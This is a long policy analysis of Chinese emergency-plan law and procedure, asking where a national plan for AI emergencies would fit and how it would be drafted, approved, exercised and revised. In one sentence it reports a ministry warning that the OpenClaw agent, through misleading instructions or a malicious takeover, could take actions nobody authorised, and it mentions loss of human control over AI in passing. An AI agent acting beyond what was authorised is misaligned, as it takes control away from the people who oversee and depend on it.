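# Where an AI emergency plan would fit in China's system of emergency plans

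## Emergency plans in China and how AI came into them

China prepares for floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents, epidemics and cyber incidents with written emergency plans (应急预案). Governments at every level, ministries, companies and village committees write them. Each plan sets out in advance who takes command in an emergency, who reports to whom, what measures to take, and which people and supplies must be ready. The plans form a hierarchy, with the National Overall Emergency Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案, here the Overall Plan) at the top. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Overall Plan in February 2025.

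The published text of that document mentions artificial intelligence (AI) only once. Chinese leaders have since called several times for emergency response to the risks of AI, and a plan for AI emergencies would need a place in the hierarchy. That place would determine which body drafts the plan, who approves it, how many departments it binds, and what AI companies would have to prepare and practise under it.

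### Plans and laws

The Measures for the Management of Emergency Plans (the Plan Measures) set the rules for writing and maintaining emergency plans. The General Office of the State Council sent them to all provinces and ministries in January 2024. Article 2 defines an emergency plan as a scheme that governments, their departments, companies and other organisations draw up beforehand so that they can respond to an emergency lawfully, quickly and in good order and keep the damage small (General Office of the State Council, *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知*, 2024).

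China also has a law on emergencies. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024; the revised text took effect on 1 November 2024. Article 2 of the revised law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm, requires emergency measures, and belongs to one of four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social safety incidents (such as terrorism, unrest and financial shocks). Four of the law's chapters cover, in chronological order, prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. These are the "four phases" that Chinese writing on emergencies constantly refers to.

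After an accident, Article 73 of the law allows a government to seal off a site, ban the use of equipment and halt production that could spread the harm. Article 12 allows it to requisition private property. Under Article 96, a company can face closure and fines of up to one million yuan if, for example, its failure to take preventive measures led to an emergency above the lowest grade.

An emergency plan assigns the work of using such powers. Under the Plan Measures, reviewers check each draft against laws and regulations, and the body responsible for a plan must revise it when the relevant legal provisions change substantially. Article 72 of the law obliges a government responding to an emergency to follow its plans as well as the statutes. When a local government issues a yellow or blue alert, the two lowest of four levels, the first measure listed in Article 66 is to activate the emergency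 plan.

The English word "plan" translates two Chinese words. A 预案 is an emergency plan in the sense just given, with instructions for responding to an emergency. A 规划 is a programme of goals and projects over several years. China's five-year plans are 规划. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in Euclera's English translation, states that its purpose is to set out the state's strategic intentions and the priorities of government work. Article 29 of the Emergency Response Law also provides for 规划 on emergencies, for building up teams, stockpiles and warning systems. A commitment to AI emergency response in a five-year plan is therefore a commitment to build something, and does not include instructions for what to do when an AI system causes serious harm.

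### Two classes of plan, and several levels

Article 7 of the Plan Measures divides emergency plans into two classes, those made by governments and their departments and those made by "units" (单位, the usual Chinese term for companies, public institutions and other organisations) and grassroots organisations. Each class contains further kinds.

| Class | Kind of plan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
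| Government and departmental plans | Overall plan | A government's general arrangements for every sort of emergency: types and grades, command, and the work before, during and after |
| | Special plan | One or several types of emergency, or another important task such as protecting key sites, where several departments have duties |
| | Departmental plan | Emergencies in one department's own sector, or that department's share of such a task |
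| Plans of units and grassroots organisations | Unit plan, including a company's | Who is responsible, which hazards to watch, whom to tell, what to do at once, how to get people out |
| | Village or neighbourhood plan | Local danger spots, passing on warnings, moving people to safety |

Plans also differ by tier of government. National, provincial, city and county governments all have overall, special and departmental plans, and townships write simpler ones. According to Article 10, a national special or departmental plan concentrates on principles, command arrangements, and the criteria for grading events and rules for reporting them. A provincial plan deals more with tiered response, teams and supplies, and a city or county plan with handling the event on the ground. Placing an AI plan in this system therefore means identifying both the kind of plan and the tier of government. The choice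 between a special and a departmental plan depends mainly on whether several departments have duties.

The Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) guides the development of the plan system as a whole and checks that plans fit together. A department drafting a national special plan must consult MEM before seeking approval. MEM's own field is workplace accidents and natural disasters, and it does not command the response to every emergency.

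The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the central body for digital matters. It also serves as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and appears in the Overall Plan under that Party name. It coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents and is the country's main regulator of public AI services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), rules the CAC issued in 2023 require providers of generative AI that can sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

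The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a supporting role in the Overall Plan, keeping emergency communications working together with the broadcasting regulator and other departments. It also runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, which it used in early 2026 to warn users about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. In the warning, which Zhang and colleagues quote, the ministry said that because the agent acts continuously, makes its own decisions and can call on outside resources, a misleading instruction or a malicious takeover could lead to actions that nobody had authorised.

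TC260 is the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and much of its guidance on AI safety. In September 2025 it issued a non-binding practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services, built on the same four phases as the Emergency Response Law. The guide shows that Chinese standard-setters found the general scheme usable for AI with little change.

### The one mention of AI in the Overall Plan

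The Overall Plan replaced a State Council decision of 2005. The public text is what Xinhua, the state news agency, published as the plan's "main contents" in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The reference to AI is in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. Local authorities and departments are to improve their monitoring networks, catch early signs of anything that might lead to an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures. They are to monitor weather, rivers, earthquakes, forests, the sea and objects in space; major hazards and key infrastructure; traffic, and where people are and how they move; infectious diseases, animal epidemics, plant pests, and food and drug safety; unusual movements in finance; network data security; and, last, "AI safety" (人工智能安全). This could equally be translated as "AI security", since 安全 means both safety and security.

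Section 1.3 of the Plan, which sorts emergencies into types, does not mention AI. Its accidents category includes workplace and transport accidents, nuclear accidents, fires, pollution, and incidents involving cybersecurity, network data security and information security.

AI also doesn't appear in section 2.1, which assigns types of emergency to central bodies. The Ministry of Public Security coordinates the response to major social safety incidents, the National Health Commission handles health emergencies, MEM handles workplace accidents and natural disasters, and the Ministry of Ecology and Environment handles pollution. The CAC, listed under its Party name, handles the three digital types from section 1.3.

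These gaps have practical effects because other parts of the system depend on the lists of types and lead bodies. Natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents come in four grades, from "general" to "especially major", and the grading criteria determine how officials report an event and which level of government responds. The national special plans set out the detailed duties of the lead bodies, and the special and departmental plans contain the conditions for starting each level of national response. The coloured public alerts exist for natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents, so if monitoring found signs of trouble with an AI system, someone would first have to classify it as, say, an impending accident before officials could issue an alert.

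That alone would not put an AI emergency outside the system. The lists in section 1.3 begin with "mainly include" (主要包括), so they are not exhaustive, and the same section states that emergencies of different types often overlap or set one another off. An AI-driven cyberattack on a power grid, for example, would still be a cybersecurity incident. For events that do not fit neatly into any category, the Party leadership and the State Council can set up a new national command body. The published text does not specify in advance who would lead when AI itself is the problem.

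Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is the fullest English-language treatment of the subject among those considered here, draw stronger conclusions from the monitoring list. They write that "China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters," noting that AI security is on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. They then infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI, by which they mean exceptionally destructive events that affect many people over a wide area.

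It is too strong to say that the Overall Plan "classifies" AI as a type of emergency. Section 1.3, headed "classification and grading of emergencies", does not include AI. AI appears in a list of things to monitor, and several other entries on that list are plainly not types of emergency, such as objects in space, the state of traffic and the movement of people. Being on the list therefore cannot by itself make something a class of emergency. Section 1.3 also refers to cybersecurity "incidents" (事件), whereas the monitoring section refers only to "AI safety".

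Network data security, the entry just before AI safety on the monitoring list, also appears among the emergency types in section 1.3 and the CAC's responsibilities in section 2.1. AI safety appears only on the monitoring list. The text doesn't show whether the drafters judged AI unready for the other two lists or expected the existing digital types to cover it.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Monitoring is meant to catch what might lead to an emergency, so the Party and the State Council have accepted, in the country's highest emergency plan, that AI could be a source of one. The entry carries some weight because the Overall Plan applies primarily to the central leadership's response to especially major emergencies. But inferring catastrophic risk from it needs other support, because the list also includes plant pests and even the lowest grade of event counts as an emergency. Zhang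 and colleagues have such support in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. However, that framework is non-binding guidance from a standards committee and a technical response centre, with far less standing than the Overall Plan.

### Calls for AI emergency response, 2025–2026

The idea of preparing for AI emergencies predates the Overall Plan. In September 2024 an international group of AI experts signed a statement asking governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The signatories included the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan. TC260 released the first draft of its response guide that December.

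Xi Jinping made the clearest statement from the top in April 2025, two months after the Overall Plan. At a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership group, he called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI (translation by Zhang and colleagues). The Overall Plan had put AI under monitoring, and Xi added warning and response. In a May white paper on national security, the State Council promised "rapid, effective response" for new technologies that affect security. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the new language on AI as covering risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and do not mention emergency response.

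The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, then adopted Xi's formula. The National People's Congress approved the plan on 12 March 2026, and the full text came out the next day (HK01, *新華社發布《十五五規劃綱要》全18篇62章 全文睇清*). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article on that year's legislative session, quotes the plan's call for risk management over the whole life of AI systems, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", and notes how closely this follows Xi's words of the previous April. A South China Morning Post report on the draft, carried by The Star as *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, describes much the same commitment and adds that the drafters wanted to define more closely the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users.

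Five-year plans steer budgets and regulatory agendas, so the passage matters more than a speech would, but it contains little detail. According to the newsletter, the only concrete dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Few such incidents would require sealing off sites or setting up a national command body. It is also largely unclear whether the passage is meant to cover a harmful chatbot, a paralysed hospital network or an AI system out of human control.

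In the same weeks, Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT who now sits on the Standing Committee of China's top political advisory body, made a more specific proposal in the *People's Daily*. He called for an emergency management mechanism for AI security that would involve many departments and hold regular drills. His article is not binding, but it comes closer than any of the official statements to describing a special plan, which is meant for arrangements that span several departments.

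The government's next programme for the emergency system was the obvious place to look for a follow-up. A State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang approved it on 21 May 2026, as CGTN (2026) reported, and the government published it on 8 June. This too is a 规划, a programme of construction up to 2030. The official accounts, Xinhua's *国务院印发《现代化应急体系建设“十五五”规划》* (2026) and, in English, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), describe it as covering workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief. They report five main tasks, 17 major projects and a general shift from reacting to events towards preventing them.

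Neither account mentions AI, either as a cause of emergencies or as a tool. The closest they come is the aim of "smart" emergency management (智慧应急), which concerns the emergency services' methods, not the dangers they face. In Xinhua's explanatory article, *“十五五”现代化应急体系有了“建设指南”* (Huang Taoming, 2026), experts talked about flood warnings, mines, fireworks factories and fire drills. Both accounts are short summaries, and the full text, which the State Council (2026) printed in its gazette of 20 June, may well deal with AI somewhere among the 17 projects. If it does, Xinhua did not count it among the main points, although the legislature had endorsed emergency response for AI three months earlier.

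AI does feature prominently in a related programme, a joint plan by MIIT and MEM for the industry that makes safety and emergency equipment. The plan sets a target of 1.4 trillion yuan in output by 2030 in the industry's key fields. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đẩy mạnh ứng dụng AI và robot* reports that it provides for specialised AI models and agents to spot hazards, assess disasters and help commanders make decisions. This is AI in the same sense as in Article 56 of the Emergency Response Law, the only article of that law to mention it. Article 56 lists AI with cloud computing and big data as a technology for officials to use in emergencies not caused by AI.

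## How special and departmental plans differ, and how each is drafted and approved

None of the speeches and programmes of 2025 and 2026 is an emergency plan. To turn their commitments on AI into a national emergency plan, a central body would have to write either a special plan or a departmental plan. The two types differ in how they are approved and in their power to make other departments act.

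### The test in Article 9

Under Article 9 of the Plan Measures, a special plan (专项应急预案) involves the duties of several departments, while a departmental plan (部门应急预案) arranges one department's own work. A department bases its plan on the overall plan, the special plans and its own duties.

Special and departmental plans differ in whose work they arrange. Subject matter does not distinguish them, because both definitions cover emergencies and name the same tasks, such as protecting key sites, safeguarding a major event or providing emergency support. Severity does not distinguish them either, because neither definition mentions it.

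Earthquakes are covered by both special and departmental plans. The general office of Inner Mongolia's government (内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅, 2025) listed the National Earthquake Emergency Plan among the bases for the region's own earthquake plan of 30 December 2025. Ten days later, Huang Taoming (2026) reported in *中国地震局:2026年将重点聚焦防震减灾规划编制等* that the China Earthquake Administration would revise the emergency plans of earthquake departments at every level during 2026. A major earthquake calls for rescue, medical care, road repair and power, so the response needs a plan that covers many departments. The earthquake service also needs instructions for its own staff, which it can write itself.

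Departmental plans rank below special plans, since a department must take the special plans into account when it writes its own. But a department probably does not have to wait for a special plan to exist. Article 26 of the Emergency Response Law requires State Council departments to base their plans on their own duties and the State Council's "relevant" emergency plans. Where there is no special plan, the Overall Plan alone would seem to meet this requirement. Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, prints the article beside two earlier drafts, and the wording for central departments did not change.

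### Borderline cases

The verb in Article 9, 涉及, means only "involve" or "touch on", and almost any serious emergency touches on several departments. Article 25 uses the same verb when it says that if a departmental plan involves other departments' duties, the department drafting it may issue it jointly with them. Read literally, Article 9 would make all these joint plans special plans, but Article 25 classes them as departmental.

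The two articles are consistent if the test is where each department's duties come from. When departments issue a plan jointly, each accepts its own duties by signing, and no higher body has to approve the whole plan. Suppose the CAC and MIIT wrote a joint plan for failures of AI services and wanted hospitals to switch to manual procedures. They would have to ask the National Health Commission for its written opinion under Article 22, and they could invite it to sign, but the Plan Measures give them no way to assign it a task without its agreement. In a special plan, the State Council approves the division of labour, so the duties do not depend on each department's signature. The Measures do not state this test, but it is the reading that gives effect to both articles.

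The State Council General Office may forward a departmental plan to other bodies "when necessary". The department still writes the plan and settles its content at a meeting, but the plan arrives under a cover note from the office that also issues special plans. Article 25 does not explain when forwarding is necessary or what legal effect it has. Few ministries would ignore a plan sent this way, so forwarding probably adds a good deal of practical weight. A forwarded plan is still a departmental plan, however, because forwarding does not add the coordination by MEM and approval by the State Council that a special plan requires.

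Conversely, a special plan may not look like a State Council document even though the State Council has approved it, because it may be issued in the name of an emergency command body (应急指挥机构). This is a headquarters that a government sets up to direct the response to emergencies, with members from several departments. Under Article 20 of the Emergency Response Law, a command body's decisions, orders and measures have the same force as those of the government that created it, and that government bears the legal responsibility. According to Wei's comparison, the draft of December 2021 let command bodies issue orders but did not specify what force those orders had; the clause on equal force first appeared in the draft of December 2023. Article 20 does not mention emergency plans, so it does not settle the rank of a plan that a command body issues, but it lets the body give binding orders when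 carrying the plan out.

The rules allow some plans to be either special or departmental. Section 5.1 of the Overall Plan applies the rules for "special or departmental" plans to plans for critical infrastructure, major events, regions and river basins. It does the same for catastrophe plans (巨灾应急预案), which national departments and very large cities may write for their sector or territory. In *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读* (2024), an interview about the Plan Measures, an MEM official described these as plans for extreme situations with a low probability and a high risk. Either a government or one of its departments may approve a catastrophe plan, so it is not automatically a special plan.

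A department that has tasks under another body's plan may need only an emergency work manual (应急工作手册). Article 17 provides for these manuals, which set out procedures and list rescue teams, equipment, contact names and telephone numbers. They support a plan but do not replace it, and the Measures set no procedure for approving them.

### A national special plan from work plan to publication

MEM and other departments draw up a work plan listing the emergency plans to write or revise, and the State Council approves it. Inclusion in the work plan shows that the State Council has agreed to the work, though Article 18 does not forbid a department to start drafting a plan that is not listed. The same article requires officials to adjust such work plans in light of the national economic and social development programme (the five-year plan). This gives the AI commitment in the 15th Five-Year Plan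 a formal route into the system of emergency plans, but it does not require anyone to write a plan on any particular subject.

A new national round of emergency plan revisions is under way. On 9 March 2026 the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau (2026), in *上海市应急管理局关于开展本市新一轮应急预案修订工作的通知*, told city departments that the national work plan for 2026 had fully started. The notice does not list the national plans in this round, so it does not indicate whether they include one on AI.

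The lead department (牵头部门) for the type of emergency then organises the drafting. It may set up a working group, led by one of its own senior officials, with members from other departments, outside experts and people who have handled emergencies. This step under Article 19 depends on the emergency having a type and that type having a lead department. The published Overall Plan gives AI emergencies neither a type nor a lead department, so someone would have to decide which department leads before drafting could begin.

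Article 21 requires three pieces of groundwork:

- A risk assessment identifies what could happen, what further emergencies might follow, and how severe and widespread the harm could be.
- A resource survey lists the available teams, equipment and sites, the help that partner regions could send, and the backup arrangements of critical infrastructure.
- A case analysis reconstructs typical past emergencies and the response to them, to work out procedures and duties for the next one.

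The MEM official said the ministry added detail here because some existing plans were hard to use in practice. Case analysis suits floods and mine accidents, which have long records. For a hazard with few past cases, the drafters would have to rely on another provision of Article 21, which lets them construct scenarios "when necessary".

While writing, the drafters must consult widely, organise an expert review, and fit the text to related emergency plans and to the implementation plans for national defence mobilisation. If the draft involves the duties of other organisations, they must ask for those organisations' opinions in writing. Article 22 requires public consultation only when the drafters judge it necessary. The revised law, which took effect after the Measures, goes a little further. Wei shows that the 2021 draft contained no duty to consult on emergency plans, the 2023 draft required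 the views of departments, organisations and experts, and the final Article 28 added "all sectors of society". Article 28 does not prescribe a public comment period.

The lead department submits the draft with a record of the opinions it received and an explanatory note. Under Article 24 the reviewers check whether the draft

- complies with laws, regulations and standards;
- meets the requirements of higher plans and connects properly with related ones;
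- has a clear structure and complete content;
- divides command and responsibility sensibly, with reasonable response levels and with measures that are specific, concise and workable;
- has the agreement of the parties concerned.

A sixth item covers anything else that needs review. The fifth item could cause the most delay in a plan that spans many departments. The Measures set no procedure for settling disagreements, so a ministry that rejects its assigned role can presumably hold up the draft until someone more senior decides.

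MEM then checks how the draft fits with other plans before it goes to the State Council. MEM has had this role since 2018, when the central leadership moved the task of coordinating the plan system from the State Council General Office to the newly created ministry. Neither the Plan Measures nor the Overall Plan gives MEM an explicit veto; both use words for coordination and consultation. The MEM official used a stronger term, 把关, which means guarding a gate. In Shanghai's version of the check, lead departments must submit the Shanghai bureau's written opinion with the draft, so the people who approve a municipal plan can see any objection.

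The State Council then approves the plan, and its General Office or the relevant command body issues it. Article 28 requires publication within 20 working days of issue, but the Measures set no deadline for the earlier steps.

Some plans are never published in full. Article 41 leaves plans that need secrecy to other rules, and Article 23 lets drafters who submit a full plan include an abridged version for public release. Because plans are normally published, the lack of a public national plan for AI emergencies is fairly good evidence that no ordinary one exists, though there could still be a secret one.

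### The departmental route

A department that writes a plan for its own sector does the same groundwork, has the same duty to consult and applies the same review criteria. The approval process is much shorter. The department discusses and decides on the plan at a meeting, then issues it in its own name.

| Step | National special plan | National departmental plan |
|---|---|---|
| Work plan | MEM and other departments draw it up; the State Council approves it | The department may draw up its own and send MEM a copy |
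| Drafting | Lead department for the type of emergency | The department itself |
| MEM's role before approval | Coordinates the draft with other plans | Article 25 requires none |
| Approval | State Council | A meeting of the department |
| Name on the plan | State Council General Office or an emergency command body | The department, alone or with others; the General Office may forward it |
| Filing | Article 26 requires none | With the State Council, directly through MEM, within 20 working days |
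| Publication | Within 20 working days, unless the plan is secret | The same |

After issuing a plan, the department files it (备案) by sending the final text and the explanatory note to MEM, which receives them on behalf of the State Council. The department also sends copies to other departments concerned. The MEM official compared this to filing regulations with justice departments. MEM can notice a conflict at this point, but the plan is already in force. Article 26 has no equivalent requirement for national special plans, presumably because the State Council has already approved them.

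### What a national plan has to contain

Under Article 10, national plans of both kinds should set out warning levels, response levels, and support such as teams, supplies and communications, in addition to the principles, command arrangements, grading criteria and reporting rules mentioned earlier. They should mainly regulate what national bodies do, while giving policy guidance to lower levels. Article 28 of the law, in Wei's text, also requires emergency plans, including national ones, to cover prevention and recovery.

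A special plan's command section must specify when the central government takes over the response. Under section 3.3.3 of the Overall Plan, the province where an emergency happens normally directs the response, even when officials initially judge the event to be major or especially major, the two highest grades. A national command body takes charge "when necessary". A special plan can replace that phrase with specific conditions, and can name the command body's members and their duties.

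These plans use three separate scales. An event's grade measures the harm and how far it extends. The warning level describes how soon an emergency may come, how it is developing and how much damage it could do. The response level determines which officials and resources the government mobilises. National responses have four levels. The response level need not follow the grade mechanically, and under the Overall Plan authorities are to raise it decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk.

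A department cannot set the first two scales freely. Under Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law, the State Council or a department it designates sets the criteria for grading events, and the Overall Plan has the same rule for warnings. When the State Council approves a special plan, it can approve new grading criteria along with it. A department acting alone would need to have or obtain this designation, or use existing criteria. This limits the departmental route for a new kind of emergency, although Article 10 lists grading among the contents of departmental plans too.

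The Overall Plan gives a general list of what to report: time, place, source of the information, nature of the event, extent and damage, casualties and missing people, likely development, and measures taken. Officials must immediately report any event that may grow into a major one, whatever its current grade. A special plan can adapt the list to its subject. For example, "place" is of little use for a faulty model that runs in thousands of organisations at once, so a plan for such a failure would have to require different information.

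Article 11 directs plans that protect critical infrastructure to focus instead on identifying a facility's key functions and parts, its hazards and safeguards, and the steps for urgently restoring service.

### The disaster relief plan as an example

The National Natural Disaster Relief Emergency Plan, which the central government revised in 2024, shows why some work needs a special plan. It covers relief for people after floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters. In an earlier edition, *国家自然灾害救助应急预案*, the National Disaster Reduction Committee organised and led relief across the country and coordinated it in major and especially major disasters. Each member body carried out relief within its own duties, and the committee's office kept departments and local governments in contact. This is plainly a special plan under Article 9. Officials could also use that edition as a reference for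 relief after other types of emergency, so a special plan can guide work beyond the hazards in its title.

The revision soon affected plans below the national level. The Chongqing Emergency Management Bureau (2024), in *关于做好汛期自然灾害救助工作的通知*, informed its districts that the national disaster office had held a meeting on relief plans on 21 March 2024 and told cities, districts, counties and townships to press ahead with revising theirs. 内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅 (2024) issued Inner Mongolia's new relief plan on 12 June, replacing one from April 2021. The General Office of the Gansu Provincial Government (2024) followed on 3 August with *甘肃省自然灾害救助应急预案*, which cited the national plan as a basis and withdrew the provincial plan in force since October 2016.

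These dates do not prove that the national text caused each revision, since a plan from 2016 was due for replacement anyway. The meeting is better evidence, because a national office there pressed governments, down to the township level, to align their plans with the national text.

Inner Mongolia's table of contents shows how much such a plan covers. The sections after the command committee cover preparation, reporting and public information, four response levels, and rules for adjusting and ending the response. Later sections cover temporary living support, the rebuilding of homes, and aid in winter and spring. Ten headings on support follow, including money, supplies, communications, medical care, transport and public order. An emergency management department does not control most of these. The Chongqing bureau, for instance, depended on local finance departments for relief money, so it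 told its district offices to coordinate with them to get the money into the budget.

### What each route gains and costs

The main advantage of a special plan is that it can divide work between departments that have no authority over one another. Those departments' own plans must conform to it, and the State Council can approve new grades and response levels as part of the plan.

A special plan takes longer to produce than a departmental one because more departments have to agree, MEM checks the result, and the State Council has to fit it into its agenda. Neither the Plan Measures nor the MEM interview gives the usual time for a national special plan. For a rough comparison, MEM began revising the Plan Measures in 2021 and the General Office issued them in January 2024, after consultation with departments, localities and the public. A single plan ought to be quicker, since the Measures cover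 the whole plan system. At city level, the Shanghai bureau told lead departments to identify revisions by the end of March 2026 and finish them by the end of the year, so it considered about nine months reasonable for updating an existing plan. A new plan on an unfamiliar hazard would probably take longer.

A special plan is also harder to change. Under Article 36, a revision that affects the command structure, the response procedure, the main measures or the grading criteria must go through drafting, approval, filing and publication again. Officials can simplify the procedure for other changes. Drafters can reduce the burden by putting technical detail in departmental plans and handbooks, which are easier to update, instead of in the special plan.

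A departmental plan can be ready much sooner, and people who know the sector write it. If the department already has the powers and staff that the response needs, State Council approval may add little. A departmental plan is weaker when the response depends on hospitals, networks, police or funds that other bodies control. The department can consult those bodies, persuade them to issue the plan jointly, or hope that the General Office forwards it. All three rely on cooperation that a special plan would have settled in advance.

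State Council approval does not guarantee that departments will work together in an actual emergency. You Zhibin, of the Central Party School's emergency management training centre, made this criticism of the whole plan system in *中国应急预案体系的建设方向探讨* (2024). He argued that the Zhengzhou rainstorm disaster of July 2021 and the COVID-19 epidemic showed an urgent need for plans to regulate command. He recommended making unified command a guiding principle of the plans, building up command headquarters alongside them, and changing the law to support both.

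His article appeared in February 2024, before the revised law and the new Overall Plan. Article 20 of the revised law now gives the orders of command bodies the force of government orders, which addresses part of his criticism. Whether the rest still applies depends on the text of each plan. A special plan that lists the duties of a dozen ministries but does not specify who decides when they disagree loses much of its advantage over a departmental plan.

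## How plans are exercised, assessed and revised

The Plan Measures require the body that drafts a plan to hold exercises, assess the plan regularly and revise it when circumstances change. An exercise is an easy way to find out whether a plan names someone to decide when ministries disagree. These duties apply to both special and departmental plans, so they would cover an AI plan of either type.

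### Exercises

Article 32 requires the responsible bodies to exercise special and departmental plans at least once every three years, and does not distinguish between national and local plans. Section 5.3 of the Overall Plan adds that national command bodies, or the departments that lead the drafting, must draw up exercise schedules and hold exercises regularly. Article 32 also requires certain places and businesses, such as flood-prone areas, power and water suppliers, mines, hospitals and schools, to hold exercises suited to their own hazards. It does not name AI developers among them.

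Article 33 sets out what evaluators should look at afterwards:

- how the participants carried out the exercise;
- whether the plan is practical and workable;
- how well command, coordination and joint response functioned;
- how emergency personnel handled their tasks;
- whether the equipment suited the job;
- what suggestions emerged for improving the plan, the preparations and the response measures.

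Exercises have no pass mark, and there is no duty to publish their results. Emergency management departments may evaluate exercises by lower-level governments and their departments, but Article 33 gives no outside body that role when a central ministry runs the exercise. It encourages plan drafters to hire outside evaluators but does not require them to. The CAC could therefore evaluate its own performance if it exercised a national AI plan.

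According to *应急演练设计与推演*, a Tsinghua University Press textbook on exercise design, a leading group of officials and experts usually oversees separate groups for planning, running, evaluating and supporting the exercise. The planning group writes a script and a handbook. Because the groups work at different stages, their staff may overlap, and the textbook recommends choosing some of the people who run the exercise from among those who planned it. This helps the exercise go smoothly, but it can hide faults, because someone who knows the script will not hesitate where a duty officer would in a real emergency.

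Exercises take two main forms. In a tabletop exercise (桌面推演), officials receive news of an imagined emergency and talk through what each would decide, order and report. In a field exercise, crews carry out the tasks with real equipment. *潍坊市2024年防汛防台风抢险综合演练评估与思考* (Wang Zhankui et al., 2024) describes how the city of Weifang, in Shandong, combined the two in 2024. The city's flood control headquarters used the 2019 rainstorm in the Bailang River basin as the scenario. In the tabletop part, officials worked through how to control floodwater across the basin. Crews then practised stopping seepage through a dyke, setting up emergency power and lighting, raising a temporary bank and rescuing people from the water.

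A tabletop exercise can reveal that two reservoir operators each expect the other to hold back water, but it can't test whether a pump will start. Wang and colleagues concluded that the Weifang exercise had met its aims, but this was not an outside assessment, because they all work for the centre that operates the Bailang River reservoir.

The Plan Measures let a plan's drafters choose the form of the exercise, and a ministry could apparently meet its duty with one tabletop exercise every three years. For an AI plan, a tabletop exercise would at least test whether it is clear who can order a service to be taken offline and who warns the hospitals that depend on it. It would not show whether those hospitals could keep working without the service.

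### Assessment and revision

An assessment examines whether a plan still fits the hazard and whether people could use it. Under Article 34, local governments and their departments assess their plans every three years "in principle". National bodies must have a system of regular assessment, but the article sets no interval.

| Duty | National special and departmental plans | Local special and departmental plans |
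|---|---|---|
| Exercise | At least once every three years | At least once every three years |
| Assessment | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Every three years in principle |
| Revision | When one of six circumstances arises | When one of six circumstances arises |

A plan does not expire when an assessment falls due. Gansu, for example, kept its previous disaster relief plan for almost eight years. This did not necessarily break any rule, because an assessment can conclude that a plan needs no change, and the current Measures date only from January 2024.

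The duty to revise comes from Article 35. The responsible body must revise a plan "promptly" (及时) in any of these circumstances:

1. Relevant provisions in laws, regulations, standards or higher plans change substantially.
2. The command body or its duties change substantially.
3. The risks change substantially.
4. Important emergency resources change substantially.
5. A real emergency or an exercise exposes problems that call for major adjustments.
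6. The body that made the plan considers a revision necessary for some other reason.

"Promptly" has no set number of days. A change in AI risks could also easily affect the grading criteria or the main measures, and revising either requires repeating the full approval procedure. Article 35 can make a revision start sooner, but it does not shorten the approval that follows.

### Whether three years is too long for AI

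A department that issued a plan in January 2024, the month the State Council's General Office issued the Plan Measures, could wait until January 2027 to exercise it for the first time. Much can change between exercises. According to the April 2026 cybersecurity bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), *資通安全網路月報*, two models that were then new, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found thousands of serious flaws in mainstream operating systems and browsers within a short time, including one that had been there for 27 years. Neither model existed when the Plan Measures were issued.

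The bulletin also cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that measures how long attackers take to turn a published software flaw into a working attack. The median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024, a period that covers two full assessment cycles under the Plan Measures. If the median fell by the same proportion each year, officials who assumed in 2018 that they had two years to repair a flaw would have found at the next assessment, in 2021, that they had about 11 days.

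These figures are second-hand, taken from a government bulletin that argued for urgent action. They measure the speed of attackers, not how often companies replace their leading models, and most of the fall predates the models that the bulletin warns about. Still, they show that a digital hazard can change drastically between two routine assessments.

Some parts of a plan go out of date more slowly than that. A national plan mostly sets out who commands, who reports to whom and how officials grade an event, none of which has to change when a company releases a new model. The bulletin advises organisations to shift their effort from preventing attacks to recovering quickly, and a procedure for restoring a hospital's records may work whichever model caused the damage. Descriptions of hazards, technical measures and contact lists are likely to go out of date faster. Drafters can put much of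 this material in departmental plans and handbooks, which are easier to change, as discussed in the previous section.

More frequent national exercises would also take up more of many departments' time. According to the MEM official who presented the Plan Measures, the Measures were partly meant to reduce excess paperwork at the grassroots. A demanding exercise every third year would be more useful than a yearly one that everyone treats as a formality.

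Chinese regulators have chosen a shorter interval for data security risk assessments. The *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 20 August. Organisations that handle important data must assess their risks every year, and again without delay when a major change could harm the data's security, as GMT8 Press reported in *The Cyberspace Administration of China, along with two other departments, jointly announce* (2026). This duty covers an organisation's own data risks and does not directly affect government emergency plans. It combines a fixed interval with a trigger for major changes, much as the Plan Measures do for local plans, but the interval is one year instead of three.

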